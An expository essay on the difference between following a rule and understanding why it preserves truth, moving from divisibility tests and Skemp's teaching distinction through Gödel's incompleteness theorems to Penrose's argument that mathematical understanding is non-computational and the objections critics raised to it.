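# Understanding versus following rules: what it takes to grasp why a rule preserves truth

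## Following a rule and seeing why it works

A person can follow a rule correctly without understanding why it works. For example, the usual test for whether a whole number is divisible by 9 is to add up its digits. The number is divisible by 9 exactly when the sum is. The digits of 4,572 add up to 18, so 4,572 is divisible by 9 (it equals 9 × 508). A child can use this test for years and get the right answer every time without knowing why adding up digits has anything to do with division.

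Teachers, logicians and philosophers of mathematics have taken an interest in what such a child is missing. The question also bears on computers, which work by applying rules. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues that knowing why a rule works lets a person reason beyond the rule. He holds that this understanding requires awareness and that no computation can capture it. Logicians and philosophers have disputed his argument since he made it.

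In the case of the test for 9, the reason is short. The 4 in 4,572 stands for four thousands, the 5 for five hundreds and the 7 for seven tens, and a thousand, a hundred and ten are each one more than a string of nines:

4,572 = 4(999 + 1) + 5(99 + 1) + 7(9 + 1) + 2

4,572 = (4 × 999 + 5 × 99 + 7 × 9) + (4 + 5 + 7 + 2)

The first bracket on the second line is a multiple of 9 whatever the digits are. So the number and its digit sum differ by a multiple of 9, and therefore leave the same remainder when divided by 9. This works in general because, as McDowell explains in *Divisibility Tests*, subtracting 1 from any power of ten gives a number whose digits are all 9s.

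Someone can stand in at least four different relations to all this.

1. Being told the result. A teacher says that 4,572 is divisible by 9, and the pupil believes it. The belief is true and comes from a good source, but it is no help with 4,581.
2. Applying the rule. The pupil adds up the digits and gets the answer for any number at all. The pupil may even know that the rule never fails, because the textbook says so.
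3. Checking a proof line by line. The pupil goes through a proof that the rule never fails and confirms that each line follows from earlier ones.
4. Seeing why the rule cannot fail.

The last two are easy to confuse. *Criteria of divisibility by 9 and 11*, a page on the mathematics website Cut the Knot, gives a proof that covers every base b at once. Dividing b by b − 1 leaves remainder 1, so every power of b also leaves remainder 1. A number is the sum of its digits, each multiplied by a power of b, so it leaves the same remainder as its digit sum. A pupil who knows the rules for adding and multiplying remainders can check each of these steps correctly without knowing which of them matter. A simple program could check them too. Checking the steps in this way is still following rules, but the rules are about remainders instead of digits.

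A person who sees that the test works because ten is one more than nine can find other tests almost at once. In base 8 the places count ones, eights, sixty-fours, 512s and so on. Each place value after the ones is one more than a multiple of 7 (8 is 7 + 1, 64 is 63 + 1, 512 is 511 + 1), so the digit sum tests for divisibility by 7. For example, 511 is 777 in base 8, and those digits add up to 21, a multiple of 7. Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed the general fact in the eighteenth century, and McDowell adds that in base 61 the digit sum tests for 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60, since all of them divide 60.

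The test for 11 takes slightly more thought. From 10 upward, the powers of ten are alternately one less and one more than a multiple of 11: 10 is 11 − 1, 100 is 99 + 1, 1,000 is 1,001 − 1, and so on. The digits therefore have to take alternate signs. For 4,576, starting from the right, 6 − 7 + 5 − 4 = 0, and 4,576 is 11 × 416. For 4,572 the alternating sum is −4, so 11 does not divide it.

The same person can also say where the original test stops working. In base ten it fails for 7, since 14 is divisible by 7 but its digit sum, 5, is not. The test relies on ten leaving remainder 1, but when divided by 7, ten leaves 3, a hundred leaves 2 and a thousand leaves 6. A test for 7 has to multiply each digit by the remainder for its place before adding, and Blaise Pascal worked out a method of this kind for every divisor, probably before 1654. The plain digit sum does work for 3, because every string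 of nines is a multiple of 3, but it fails for 27, whose own digit sum is only 9.

Being told why a rule works isn't enough to understand it. A pupil can repeat "because ten is one more than nine" without knowing what that has to do with digits. Philosophers use the word *grasp* for the mental relation to the reason that this pupil lacks, and they disagree about whether it is an experience or an ability.

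### Rules without reasons

The British educational psychologist Richard Skemp drew the same contrast in mathematics teaching in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (1976), using two terms he credited to Stieg Mellin-Olsen of Bergen University. Relational understanding is "knowing both what to do and why". Instrumental understanding is having a rule and being able to use it. Skemp had earlier dismissed it as "rules without reasons", but he changed his mind when he discovered that many pupils and teachers mean exactly this by "understanding". For example, a pupil with a page of correct answers who is told he doesn't really understand will point to the answers.

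One boy whom Skemp tried to help had learnt to multiply decimals by dropping the points, multiplying the whole numbers, and putting the point back to leave as many decimal places as the two original numbers had in total. For 4.8 × 0.6 this gives 2.88, which is right. The boy then used the same method for division and got 4.8 ÷ 0.6 = 0.08, when the correct answer is 8. Tenths multiplied by tenths give hundredths, so the decimal places add up, but tenths divided by tenths give units. Skemp didn't think the boy stupid for extending a rule that worked to a case that looked similar, since he had no way to tell that it didn't apply there. In another class, a student teacher asked for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards and got the answer "300 square centimetres", with the explanation that area is always in square centimetres.

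These classroom stories don't show how common the problem is. Skemp also acknowledged that instrumental learning is quicker and gives a struggling child some success, and that mathematicians who know why a method works often apply it without thinking about the reason. So a person can understand a rule without thinking about why it works each time they use it.

Skemp compared the two kinds of understanding with two ways of knowing a town. A visitor can memorise a few routes (left at the post office, straight on past the church) but be lost after one wrong turn. A visitor with a mental map can work out a route between any two places on it. Somebody watching the visitor walk from A to B cannot tell whether the visitor is using a memorised route or a map. Skemp thought that an examiner reading written answers has much the same difficulty, and that talking with the pupil was almost certainly the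 best way to find out. A pupil might have memorised the tests for 9, for 11 and for 7 in base 8 as three separate routes. Success on new problems makes that less likely, but no finite list of problems can rule it out.

### Rules of inference and formal systems

Unlike the digit-sum test, which takes a number and gives a yes or no, the most important rules in logic take statements, called premises, and give another statement, called the conclusion. These *rules of inference* permit that step based only on the statements' form. The best-known is modus ponens: from A and "if A then B", infer B. For example, from "the digits of 4,572 add up to 18" and "if the digits of 4,572 add up to 18, then 4,572 is divisible by 9", we can infer "4,572 is divisible by 9".

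A rule is *truth-preserving* if it never yields a false conclusion from true premises. Modus ponens, which infers B from A and "if A then B", is truth-preserving, but inferring A from B and "if A then B" is not. For example, if a number ends in 0 then it is even, but 4,572 is even and does not end in 0.

A *formal system* is a fixed set of axioms, or starting statements, together with rules of inference. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires a mechanical procedure for deciding whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step uses a rule correctly, so checking a proof takes no judgement. The standard example is Peano arithmetic. It has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and if, whenever a number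 has it, the next number does too. Induction supplies infinitely many axioms, one for each property the system's language can express, but a mechanical procedure can still recognise them.

A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Anyone who believes that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the whole numbers, and that its rules preserve truth, can argue that the system is sound. The first line of a proof is an axiom, so it is true. Each later line is either another axiom or follows from earlier true lines by a rule that preserves truth, so it is true too. This argument explains why the whole system works, as the strings of nines explained why the digit-sum test works. A person could write proofs in Peano arithmetic for a lifetime without thinking of it.

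*Consistency* is weaker than soundness. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system need not be sound. For example, a system with no rules and the single axiom "4,572 is odd" is consistent because it proves only that axiom, which is false.

A *Π1-sentence* (read "pi-one") is a statement that some specified computation never halts. Suppose a program goes through 1, 2, 3 and so on, compares the digit-sum test for 9 with actual division, and halts at the first number where they disagree. "This program never halts" is a true Π1-sentence. The argument about strings of nines proves it, but running the program never would. The corresponding program for 7 in base ten halts at 14. In the same way, any false Π1-sentence can be shown false by running the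 computation until it halts.

The *Gödel sentence* of a system F, written G(F), is a Π1-sentence about F's own proofs. A convenient choice is the assertion that F is consistent. For Peano arithmetic, a program could generate the system's proofs one by one and halt if it reached a proof of 0 = 1. G(F) is then the statement that this program never halts. The logician Kurt Gödel himself constructed a different sentence, which is true exactly when F does not prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that F can prove the two equivalent, so either can be used for most purposes.

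### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931. With a later improvement by J. Barkley Rosser, they come to this:

- First theorem: if a formal system F is consistent and can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then there are statements in the language of F that F can neither prove nor disprove.
- Second theorem: if such a system F is consistent, then F cannot prove that F is consistent. In other words, F does not prove G(F).

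In the first theorem, "unprovable" always means unprovable in a particular system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. The theorem does not show that some truths are beyond all proof, though people often read it that way. Adding G(F) to F as a new axiom gives a larger system that proves G(F) in one line, though the larger system has a Gödel sentence of its own. The second theorem does not rule out a conclusive argument for the consistency of F by other means, and mathematicians have such an argument for many systems. The soundness argument for Peano arithmetic is an example. Anyone who accepts it must accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic does not prove if it is consistent.

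G(F) is true only if F is consistent, so a reasoner needs some reason to trust F before asserting G(F). F can itself prove that if F is consistent, then Gödel's original sentence is true. Consistency alone is a weak reason to trust a system, because a consistent system can have a false axiom about the rules it contains. An example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the added axiom is false, but the extended system is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof in Peano arithmetic of Peano arithmetic's own consistency.

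### Two meanings of "conscious"

Penrose's claim about awareness needs a different distinction, between two things that are both called consciousness. The philosopher Ned Block (1995) drew it in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, where he called consciousness a "mongrel concept." A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it, as with a pain or the sight of a red square. Block admitted that he could not define this without circularity and could only point to it. A state is *access-conscious* if its content is available as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech.

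Block gives the example of a person deep in conversation who suddenly realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been going outside the window for some time. On Block's account, the person experienced the noise all along, and the content of that experience became available for thought and report at noon.

For the opposite case, access without experience, Block started from blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet guess well above chance whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. They can't use the information without prompting, so they lack access as well as (apparently) experience. Block then imagined a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself, so that he simply knows there is an X on his blind side, with no visual experience of it. Block knew of no real cases and found their apparent absence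 striking. He also thought it conceivable that a robot computationally identical to a person might have no experience at all, though he granted that this was very controversial.

Block wanted to show that people confuse two meanings of "consciousness" when they conclude that experience serves reasoning because access-consciousness obviously does. The same confusion can arise with the test for divisibility by 9. Someone who sees why the test works can use the fact that ten is one more than nine to explain it and to derive new tests, so that fact is access-conscious. It doesn't follow that a felt experience of understanding helped them do this. Superblindsight doesn't show that experience played no part, though, since what lacks experience there is a state of the visual system. Block said that the superblindsighter's *thought* that there is an X is conscious in both senses, and grasping a reason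 seems much more like having a thought than like seeing an X.

This leaves open whether a system that works by following rules can see why its rules cannot fail, as a person can with the digit-sum test, and whether seeing this requires experience. Penrose answers no to the first question and yes to the second, but someone who thinks a rule-following system could have experiences might answer yes to both.

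## Penrose's argument that trust in a rule reaches beyond the rule

Penrose made his case in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and has since restated it in replies to critics and in talks. The second book uses an example that, like the digit-sum test, needs only school arithmetic.

Put one dot on a page and surround it with a hexagon of 6 dots, then a larger hexagon of 12, then one of 18. The total number of dots goes 1, 7, 19, 37, and Penrose calls these the hexagonal numbers. Adding them up from the start gives:

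1 = 1³

1 + 7 = 8 = 2³

1 + 7 + 19 = 27 = 3³

1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64 = 4³

The website Geometry Matters quotes Penrose asking the reader to find a sum of successive hexagonal numbers, starting from 1, that is not a cube. A program for this computation would keep adding the next hexagonal number and halt at the first total that isn't a cube. Penrose says that the program will run for ever, and this claim is a Π1-sentence.

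Running the program can't establish this. Even if the first billion totals are all cubes, the next one might not be.

Algebra can prove that the first n hexagonal numbers add up to n³. The rings around the central dot hold 6, 12, 18 dots and so on, so the nth hexagonal number is 1 + 6(1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)), or 3n² − 3n + 1. The difference between two successive cubes, n³ − (n − 1)³, is also 3n² − 3n + 1. So if the first n − 1 hexagonal numbers add up to (n − 1)³, adding the nth brings the total to n³. The first total is 1³, so by induction every total is a cube. A reader can check every step and still think the connection between hexagons and cubes is a coincidence.

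A third way is to build the cubes. A 2 × 2 × 2 cube of 8 balls becomes a 3 × 3 × 3 cube when a new layer covers the three faces that meet at one corner. The first face of the layer takes 9 balls, the second 6 more and the third 4 more, since neighbouring faces share an edge, for a total of 19. Futility Closet's *Cube Route* (2024) explains that someone who looks straight down the cube's diagonal at that corner sees the new layer as a hexagon, with the corner ball as the central dot. No ball in the layer lies directly behind another, so the layer has exactly as many balls as the hexagon has dots. Every hexagonal number is therefore one layer of a cube, and the layers add up to a cube.

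A person who has seen this can use the idea elsewhere. Adding an L-shaped border to a square of dots makes the next square. Starting from one dot, the borders contain 3, 5, 7 dots and so on, so consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 must add up to a square (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16).

Peano arithmetic can prove the result by the induction above, so a program that searched through the proofs of Peano arithmetic would eventually find it. The example therefore doesn't show that understanding goes beyond computation. To show that, Penrose needs an argument that applies to every procedure at once.

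### Applying a procedure to itself

Replying to nine critics in the journal *Psyche*, Penrose (1996) traced his view to a logic course by a lecturer named Steen, which he sat in on as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952–53. Until then he had probably held a view close to what people now call strong AI, that the brain's activity is just that of a computer. He had also worried that Gödel had found truths no human could ever reach. Steen's lectures persuaded him that Gödel had instead shown how to go beyond any system of rules, so long as one could trust the rules.

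The version of Penrose's argument in *Shadows of the Mind* draws heavily on Alan Turing's proof, from the 1930s, that no algorithm can decide for every computation whether it halts. All the computations that take one whole number as input can be put in a numbered list, with C(q, n) standing for computation number q applied to the number n. One such computation searches for a whole number that is not the sum of n squares. It halts at 7 when n = 3, but it never halts when n = 4, because every whole number is the sum of four squares, as Lagrange proved.

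Suppose that A is a procedure for certifying that computations never halt. Given q and n, A halts if it has established that C(q, n) never halts. Otherwise A may run forever. A is sound if it never halts when C(q, n) does. A can be as sophisticated as anyone likes, and could include the algebra of hexagonal numbers and every other method mathematicians know.

1. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends only on n, so it is a computation that takes one whole number as input.
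2. The list contains every such computation, so this one is on it somewhere, say at number k. In other words, C(k, n) is the same computation as A(n, n), whatever n is.
3. Let n be k. Then C(k, k) is the same computation as A(k, k).
4. Suppose that A(k, k) halts. Since A is sound, C(k, k) never halts. But these are the same computation, so this is a contradiction. Therefore A(k, k) never halts.
5. C(k, k) is the same computation, so it never halts either. A can only certify this by halting, which it doesn't do, so A never certifies it.

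Someone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and learn that C(k, k) never halts, although A can't establish this. Step 4 depends on A being sound, because an unsound A might halt on this case and so falsely certify that C(k, k) never halts. Adding the missing answer to A doesn't help, because the improved procedure is a new computation with its own number on the list, and the same steps produce a new case that it misses.

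Penrose then asks what happens if A contains all the procedures that mathematicians can use to establish that computations never halt. If they also knew that A was sound, they would know that C(k, k) never halts. But they would have established this by a method that A lacks, which contradicts the assumption that A contains all their methods. The blog Quantum Nonlinearity (2015) quotes the passage in which Penrose concludes that no A can be a complete account of these procedures, and that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to ascertain mathematical truth. Penrose calls this conclusion G, which is distinct from the Gödel sentence G(F).

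Conclusion G is weaker than the claim that the mind is not a computer, because of the word "knowably". It allows that mathematicians might follow an algorithm that is unsound, that they could never know, or that they could know without realising it was theirs. Penrose accepted these as logical possibilities but doubted that they were plausible explanations. He was struck that none of the nine critics had disputed G itself. Feferman (1995), a logician among the nine, did find mistakes in the treatment of logic in *Shadows of the Mind*, as Penrose acknowledged. The most serious was a misunderstanding of how omega-consistency, a stronger condition than consistency, relates to Gödel's first theorem. Penrose corrected it in later printings and said that it affected none of his essential arguments. The critics mostly attacked the step from G to a non-computational mind, and the book offers a further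 argument for that step.

### What trusting a system involves

Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, gives the argument in terms of a formal system F. Suppose someone believes certain Π1-sentences because F proves them. If F were inconsistent, it would also prove that 2 = 3, since in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, and its proofs would be no reason to believe anything. Anyone who relies on F's proofs is therefore relying on F to be consistent. That same trust should lead them to accept G(F), the statement that F is consistent, even though by Gödel's second theorem F doesn't prove it.

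This is the centre of Penrose's case. A consistent system can still prove falsehoods, so Penrose considers only Π1-sentences, for which he says consistency is enough to rule out false theorems. A Π1-sentence is equivalent to the claim that some computation never halts. If the sentence is false, the computation does halt, and F can prove this by going through its steps. F would contradict itself if it also proved the Π1-sentence, so a consistent F proves no false Π1-sentences.

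Drew McDermott, a computer scientist and one of the nine critics, had said he couldn't see how mathematical reasoning could be both informal and guaranteed accurate. Penrose answered that this was exactly the difficulty that leads to his view. A computer can check that each line of a proof follows the rules, but guaranteeing that the conclusion is true also requires guaranteeing the rules themselves. Anyone who can do that can also guarantee that the rules never lead to a contradiction, and this claim is the Gödel sentence, which the rules don't prove.

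The argument leaves open where the trust comes from. For Peano arithmetic, it can come from the argument that the system is sound. Someone who had only been told that F was reliable would also have a reason to accept G(F), but that reason would be only as good as their reason to believe what they were told. Accepting the theorems one at a time is also different from accepting that all of them are true. Penrose's claim is about someone who thinks about the system as a whole and asks whether to trust its rules.

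If such a person accepts G(F) and adds it to F as an axiom, the same reasoning leads them to accept the larger system's Gödel sentence too. In the foreword, Penrose extends this process beyond computers. He imagines a device called an oracle that correctly determines whether any Π1-sentence is true, which no ordinary computer can do. A version of the diagonal argument still applies to machines that can consult the oracle, so a person who trusts such a machine can go beyond it as well. The same holds for what he calls a cautious oracle, which deals with more complicated sentences but may report that it can't answer, or never reply. Penrose says people have a never-ending ability to "stand back" and contemplate whatever structure they were using before. He expects its source to lie in undiscovered physics, in the way quantum states collapse in the brain, but says it's hard to imagine how a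 physical theory could include such an ability.

### Goodstein's theorem

Gödel sentences are about formal systems, and few people other than logicians care whether a particular one is true. Penrose also uses an example about ordinary whole numbers, which the logician Reuben Goodstein published in 1944.

We can write any whole number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents the same way, and their exponents, until no number larger than 2 appears. For example, 18 is 16 + 2, which is 2^(2²) + 2. We then change every 2 into a 3 and subtract 1. This turns 18 into 3^(3³) + 3 − 1, which is 7,625,597,484,989. Next we write the result the same way using powers of 3, change every 3 into a 4, and subtract 1 again. We repeat this with 4 and 5, and so on. Goodstein's theorem is that the sequence always reaches 0, whatever number it starts from.

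The case of 3, which is 2 + 1, is easy to check. Changing the 2 into a 3 gives 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 3. Changing that 3 into a 4 and subtracting 1 leaves 3 again. The base is now 4, so the 3 is three units. Later changes of base don't affect it, and each remaining step only subtracts 1. The whole sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

The sequence that starts from 4 looks quite different:

| Base | The number in that base | Value |
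|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2² | 4 |
| 3 | 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2 | 26 |
| 4 | 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1 | 41 |
| 5 | 2 × 5² + 2 × 5 + 0 | 60 |
| 6 | 2 × 6² + 1 × 6 + 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 2 × 7² + 1 × 7 + 4 | 109 |

The values keep growing for a very long time. The sequence does reach 0, but only after 3 × 2^402653211 − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits. No computer will ever confirm this by running the sequence.

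But a person can see that the sequence must reach 0 by looking at the multipliers instead of the values. From base 3 onward they go (2, 2, 2), (2, 2, 1), (2, 2, 0), (2, 1, 5), (2, 1, 4). Changing the base doesn't affect them. Subtracting 1 lowers the last multiplier that isn't already 0 and resets any after it to a higher number. When the middle multiplier fell from 2 to 1, the last one rose from 0 to 5, but it has to fall to 0 again before another multiplier can change. The middle one can only go up when the first goes down, and the first can only go down twice. So all three eventually reach 0, however large the resets are.

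Larger starting numbers need a more powerful version of the same idea, because the exponents also change with the base. Goodstein compared the expressions using infinite ordinals, which extend the counting order beyond all the whole numbers. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, subtracting 1 makes it smaller, and a sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever. As Menon explains, this proof uses transfinite induction, which is stronger than the induction in Peano arithmetic.

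Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, so any proof needs something stronger. Peano arithmetic can prove, for any particular starting number, that the sequence from that number reaches 0, but it can't prove that all the sequences do. Somebody who believes that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true can take the last step, because there is a proof for each starting number and so each sequence must reach 0. This is why Penrose says that the theorem is out of reach of Peano arithmetic unless one adds a "Gödelization" step. Adding G(F) isn't enough, though. Goodstein's theorem says that infinitely many computations halt, so it isn't a Π1-sentence, and proving it requires trusting what Peano arithmetic proves about computations halting, not just trusting that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

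Goodstein's theorem is a good example of people understanding why something is true when a familiar set of rules can't prove it. It doesn't show that people can go beyond all rules, because the usual axioms of set theory (the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms) are enough to prove it, and a computer can apply those too. Penrose's answer is that set theory is also a formal system, so anyone who trusts it can use Gödel's procedure to find Π1-sentences that it doesn't prove. That answer relies on his general argument, not on Goodstein's theorem. Penrose has still kept using the example. The introduction to Penrose, Severino and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Natural Intelligence*, lists it among those he gave at a 2018 conference in Milan to show that understanding "is not achieved by rules".

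### Could the rules be obscure?

Under Conclusion G, mathematicians might still be following a sound algorithm that none of them could ever recognize as sound. Penrose had already argued against this possibility in *The Emperor's New Mind*.

In his book, Penrose began with a single mathematician. He argued that if the mathematician's mind works entirely by an algorithm, then the algorithm can't deal with its own Gödel proposition. Wright (1995) quotes the passage in *Intuitionists Are Not Turing Machines*. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had published essentially the same argument in 1961. But Penrose (1990), summarising the book in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, conceded that there is no contradiction yet, because the mathematician may have no way of knowing what the algorithm is, and so no way of constructing the proposition.

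Penrose therefore considered mathematicians as a group. They can settle disagreements by argument to a degree that almost no other discipline can match. An error-free argument that convinces one mathematician will convince another who fully grasps it. This includes the argument that anyone who trusts a system should also accept its Gödel proposition. Penrose concluded that if mathematicians use algorithms to judge truth, those algorithms must all be equivalent to one universal system, though they may seem to differ from person to person. Mathematicians could never know that this was the system they used, or they would construct its Gödel proposition and see that it was true. So the system would have to be so complicated or obscure that they could never know it to be valid.

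Penrose thought that this "flies in the face of what mathematics is all about". Mathematicians "do not bow down to the authority of some obscure rules" that they can never hope to understand. They must be able to see, at least in principle, that each step of an argument comes down to something simple and obvious. He called this as blatant a reduction to absurdity as one could hope for short of a mathematical proof. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), a review of the later book, the philosopher David Chalmers reports that Penrose makes a similar claim there, finding it extremely implausible that people's reasoning relies on rules of inference that they would find "fundamentally dubious".

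Penrose is surely right that mathematicians wouldn't accept a published theorem just because an unexplained procedure had approved it, any more than a good teacher would accept "the textbook says so" as the reason the digit-sum test works. But this may not rule out an obscure algorithm in the brain, because a mathematician can see why each step of a proof is valid without knowing how their brain enables them to see it. Penrose replied that mathematicians are "really doing what they think they are doing", and said this simple form of the argument had always been good enough for him. For those who disagree, he also asked how such an algorithm could have come to exist.

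### Where correct answers come from

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, another of the nine critics, pointed out that everything a person says or writes in a lifetime is finite, so some computer program could produce the same output, if only by storing it in advance. On this view, nobody could tell from what mathematicians do that anything non-computational was involved.

Penrose thought that this proved too much. Astronomers have recorded only a finite number of observations of the solar system, and a large enough computer could store those too, but that would be no reason to stop drawing conclusions about gravity from them. He also thought the comparison unfair, because a program that converses from stored answers needs one for every question somebody might ask and for every possible follow-up. Even with only ten possible questions at each turn, a conversation of twenty questions could go in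 10^20 ways. The store therefore grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a person needs no such store. Penrose expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer that had no real understanding.

Penrose's main reply was about where the answers come from. Suppose a list gives the correct answer for each of many computations. It says, for example, that the program that tests the digit-sum rule for 9 never halts, that the corresponding program for 7 halts at 14, and that the hexagonal-number program never halts. A computer can print this list without understanding any of it, but somebody had to decide what to put on it. They had to know that the hexagonal-number program never halts, which they couldn't have found out by running it. Penrose said that anyone who wrote such a list without understanding would have to be absurdly lucky to get the answers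 right. So a critic who imagines a list of correct answers has already assumed that the programmer has the understanding in dispute.

Penrose had made a related point in 1990. For any single computation, a trivial algorithm gives the correct answer to whether it halts, because either always printing "yes" or always printing "no" will be right. The difficulty is knowing which to use, which he said takes insight.

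This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a stored list explains understanding, but it doesn't show that the programmer's understanding is non-computational. The list could still have come from a programmer whose brain worked by an algorithm, and the question would then be how the brain got that algorithm.

Penrose answers that with an argument from natural selection. Gödel hadn't been able to rule out a theorem-proving machine that produced exactly the truths human mathematicians can in principle perceive. The machine would be sound, and people might even come across it, but they could never see that it was sound. Penrose accepted that a machine of this kind, limited to Π1-sentences, was logically possible, but he thought it very far-fetched that evolution could have produced it. The algorithm would have to give correct answers to questions that even the axioms of set theory can't settle,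 and no such question affected whether our remote ancestors survived. In the foreword, Penrose makes the same point using Goodstein's theorem. People can readily see that the theorem is true, so the algorithm in their brains would already have to go beyond Peano arithmetic. How natural selection had put it there would be, he says, "a total mystery".

Penrose also doubted that natural selection could improve algorithms in the way the strong AI view seems to require. A random change to the instructions of a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, will almost certainly make it useless rather than slightly different. And natural selection acts only on what an algorithm produces, which Penrose thought was a hopelessly inefficient way to find a better one.

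Penrose holds that natural selection favoured a general ability to understand things. This ability would have helped our ancestors in many ways, and their descendants could later apply it to mathematics. This plausibly explains why people can do mathematics that evolution never prepared them for. But the explanation depends on the ability being general, and an algorithm can be general too, so Penrose still needs the argument from Gödel to show that the ability isn't an algorithm. He adds that understanding requires awareness, so natural selection could also have favoured consciousness because it makes understanding possible.

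## Objections to the Gödelian argument and Penrose's answers

Most critics accept Conclusion G, that mathematicians are not using a knowably sound algorithm, but they deny that much follows from it about whether the mind is a computer.

### Knowing that the system is consistent

*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2020) traces the dispute back to Ernest Nagel and James Newman, whose popular book on Gödel's proof used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines. The philosopher Hilary Putnam criticised them in 1960, a year before Lucas published his article. He objected that someone who looks at a system F usually knows only that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove this conditional too.

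The conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)" is trivial if G(F) is the assertion that F is consistent. It needs a proof if G(F) is Gödel's original sentence, which is true exactly when F doesn't prove it. Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that the proof of Gödel's first theorem is itself arithmetic. The proof shows that a consistent F doesn't prove the sentence, and it can be carried out in Peano arithmetic or any system that contains it. So F can prove the same conditional that the person knows. The person can go further and conclude G(F) only if they also know that F is consistent.

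People have no general ability to know whether a formal system is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his own axioms for set theory until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Cheng points out that no algorithm can determine which systems are consistent either.

Suppose someone tries to outdo every machine by following a computable procedure, without checking whether each machine is consistent. For every machine whose output is consistent, the procedure gives a sentence that the machine doesn't produce. Cheng, following the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski, shows that the sentences the procedure gives are inconsistent with each other. Because the procedure is computable, some machine produces exactly those sentences. If they were consistent, the procedure would have to give a sentence that this machine doesn't produce, but the machine produces every sentence the procedure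 gives. So anyone who claims to outdo every machine in this way will end up contradicting themselves.

Penrose's argument is about systems that people already rely on, and relying on a system means relying on its consistency. He therefore doesn't need people to be able to judge the consistency of every system. This is a reasonable answer to Putnam, but it makes the argument depend on how people came to trust the system.

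### Trust with and without understanding

Suppose a reliable logician tells a student that F is sound. The student has never looked at F's axioms and doesn't know why any of its rules preserve truth. The student can still conclude that G(F) is true, even though F doesn't prove it.

Chalmers made a similar point in *Computing the thinkable*, one of the 1990 commentaries on *The Emperor's New Mind*. He said that people can "see" that Gödel sentences are true because they have a "built-in faith" that their mathematical systems are consistent. He thought it wouldn't be difficult, in principle, to build the same faith into a machine. A program that adds G(F) to F as an axiom would be enough.

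So the step from F to G(F) requires trusting F, and it works the same way whether or not that trust comes from understanding. Understanding matters because it can justify the trust. The student has a good reason to accept G(F) only because the logician has a good reason to think F is sound. The student is like a pupil who knows from a textbook that the digit-sum test never fails.

If the logician vouches only for F's consistency, the student can accept G(F) but can't safely add it to F. Feferman's example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is, so its Gödel sentence is true. But the Gödel sentence implies that Peano arithmetic, which is part of the system, is consistent. That contradicts the false axiom, so adding the sentence would make the system inconsistent.

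Cheng says that people who talk about adding consistency statements forever overlook that this requires a stronger condition than consistency, called 1-consistency. A system is 1-consistent if it never proves that some number has a mechanically checkable property while also proving, for each number in turn, that it lacks the property. Penrose's never-ending ability to stand back from a system therefore needs more than trust that the system is consistent. Understanding why the system's axioms are true is enough, because adding a true sentence to true axioms leaves them all true.

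Feferman reads Penrose as saying that this trust comes from understanding what F's statements are about. He replies that there are other ways to become confident in a system. Logicians can sometimes prove that F is consistent if F′, a system they have better reasons to accept, is consistent. They have done this for several systems that use infinite sets in ways some mathematicians find doubtful. Feferman adds that all the mathematics needed for science can apparently be done in a system that reduces to Peano arithmetic in this way. A mathematician can therefore have a good reason to trust F without being able to see that its axioms are true of infinite sets. They still need a reason to trust F′, though, and the reductions must eventually end with a system they trust for some other reason.

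### Rules too complex to check

Paul Benacerraf argued in an influential 1967 criticism of Lucas that a person might be a machine but be unable to find out which one. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers says we should expect this. If some sound system F captures all our reasoning, Gödel's theorem implies that we can't prove F consistent by that reasoning alone. F might be as complicated as the brain, and we have no reason to think we could tell whether a system that complicated was consistent by looking at it.

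Penrose had said that we could see that F's axioms were true, and that we wouldn't rely on rules we found fundamentally dubious. Chalmers answered that a computational model of the brain needn't have axioms and rules. It might take in a statement and eventually output "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into a system with axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the original program. In that case we wouldn't find the rules dubious, but we wouldn't be able to tell whether they were valid either.

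The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield had argued briefly in 1990 that a mathematician's program could be too complex for anyone to survey, even though mathematics has rigorous standards of proof. The logician Martin Davis, who also commented on the book, had a simpler explanation for the agreement among mathematicians that impressed Penrose. An algorithm can check a proof in ordinary logic, so it's no surprise that mathematicians who accept the same axioms agree about proofs.

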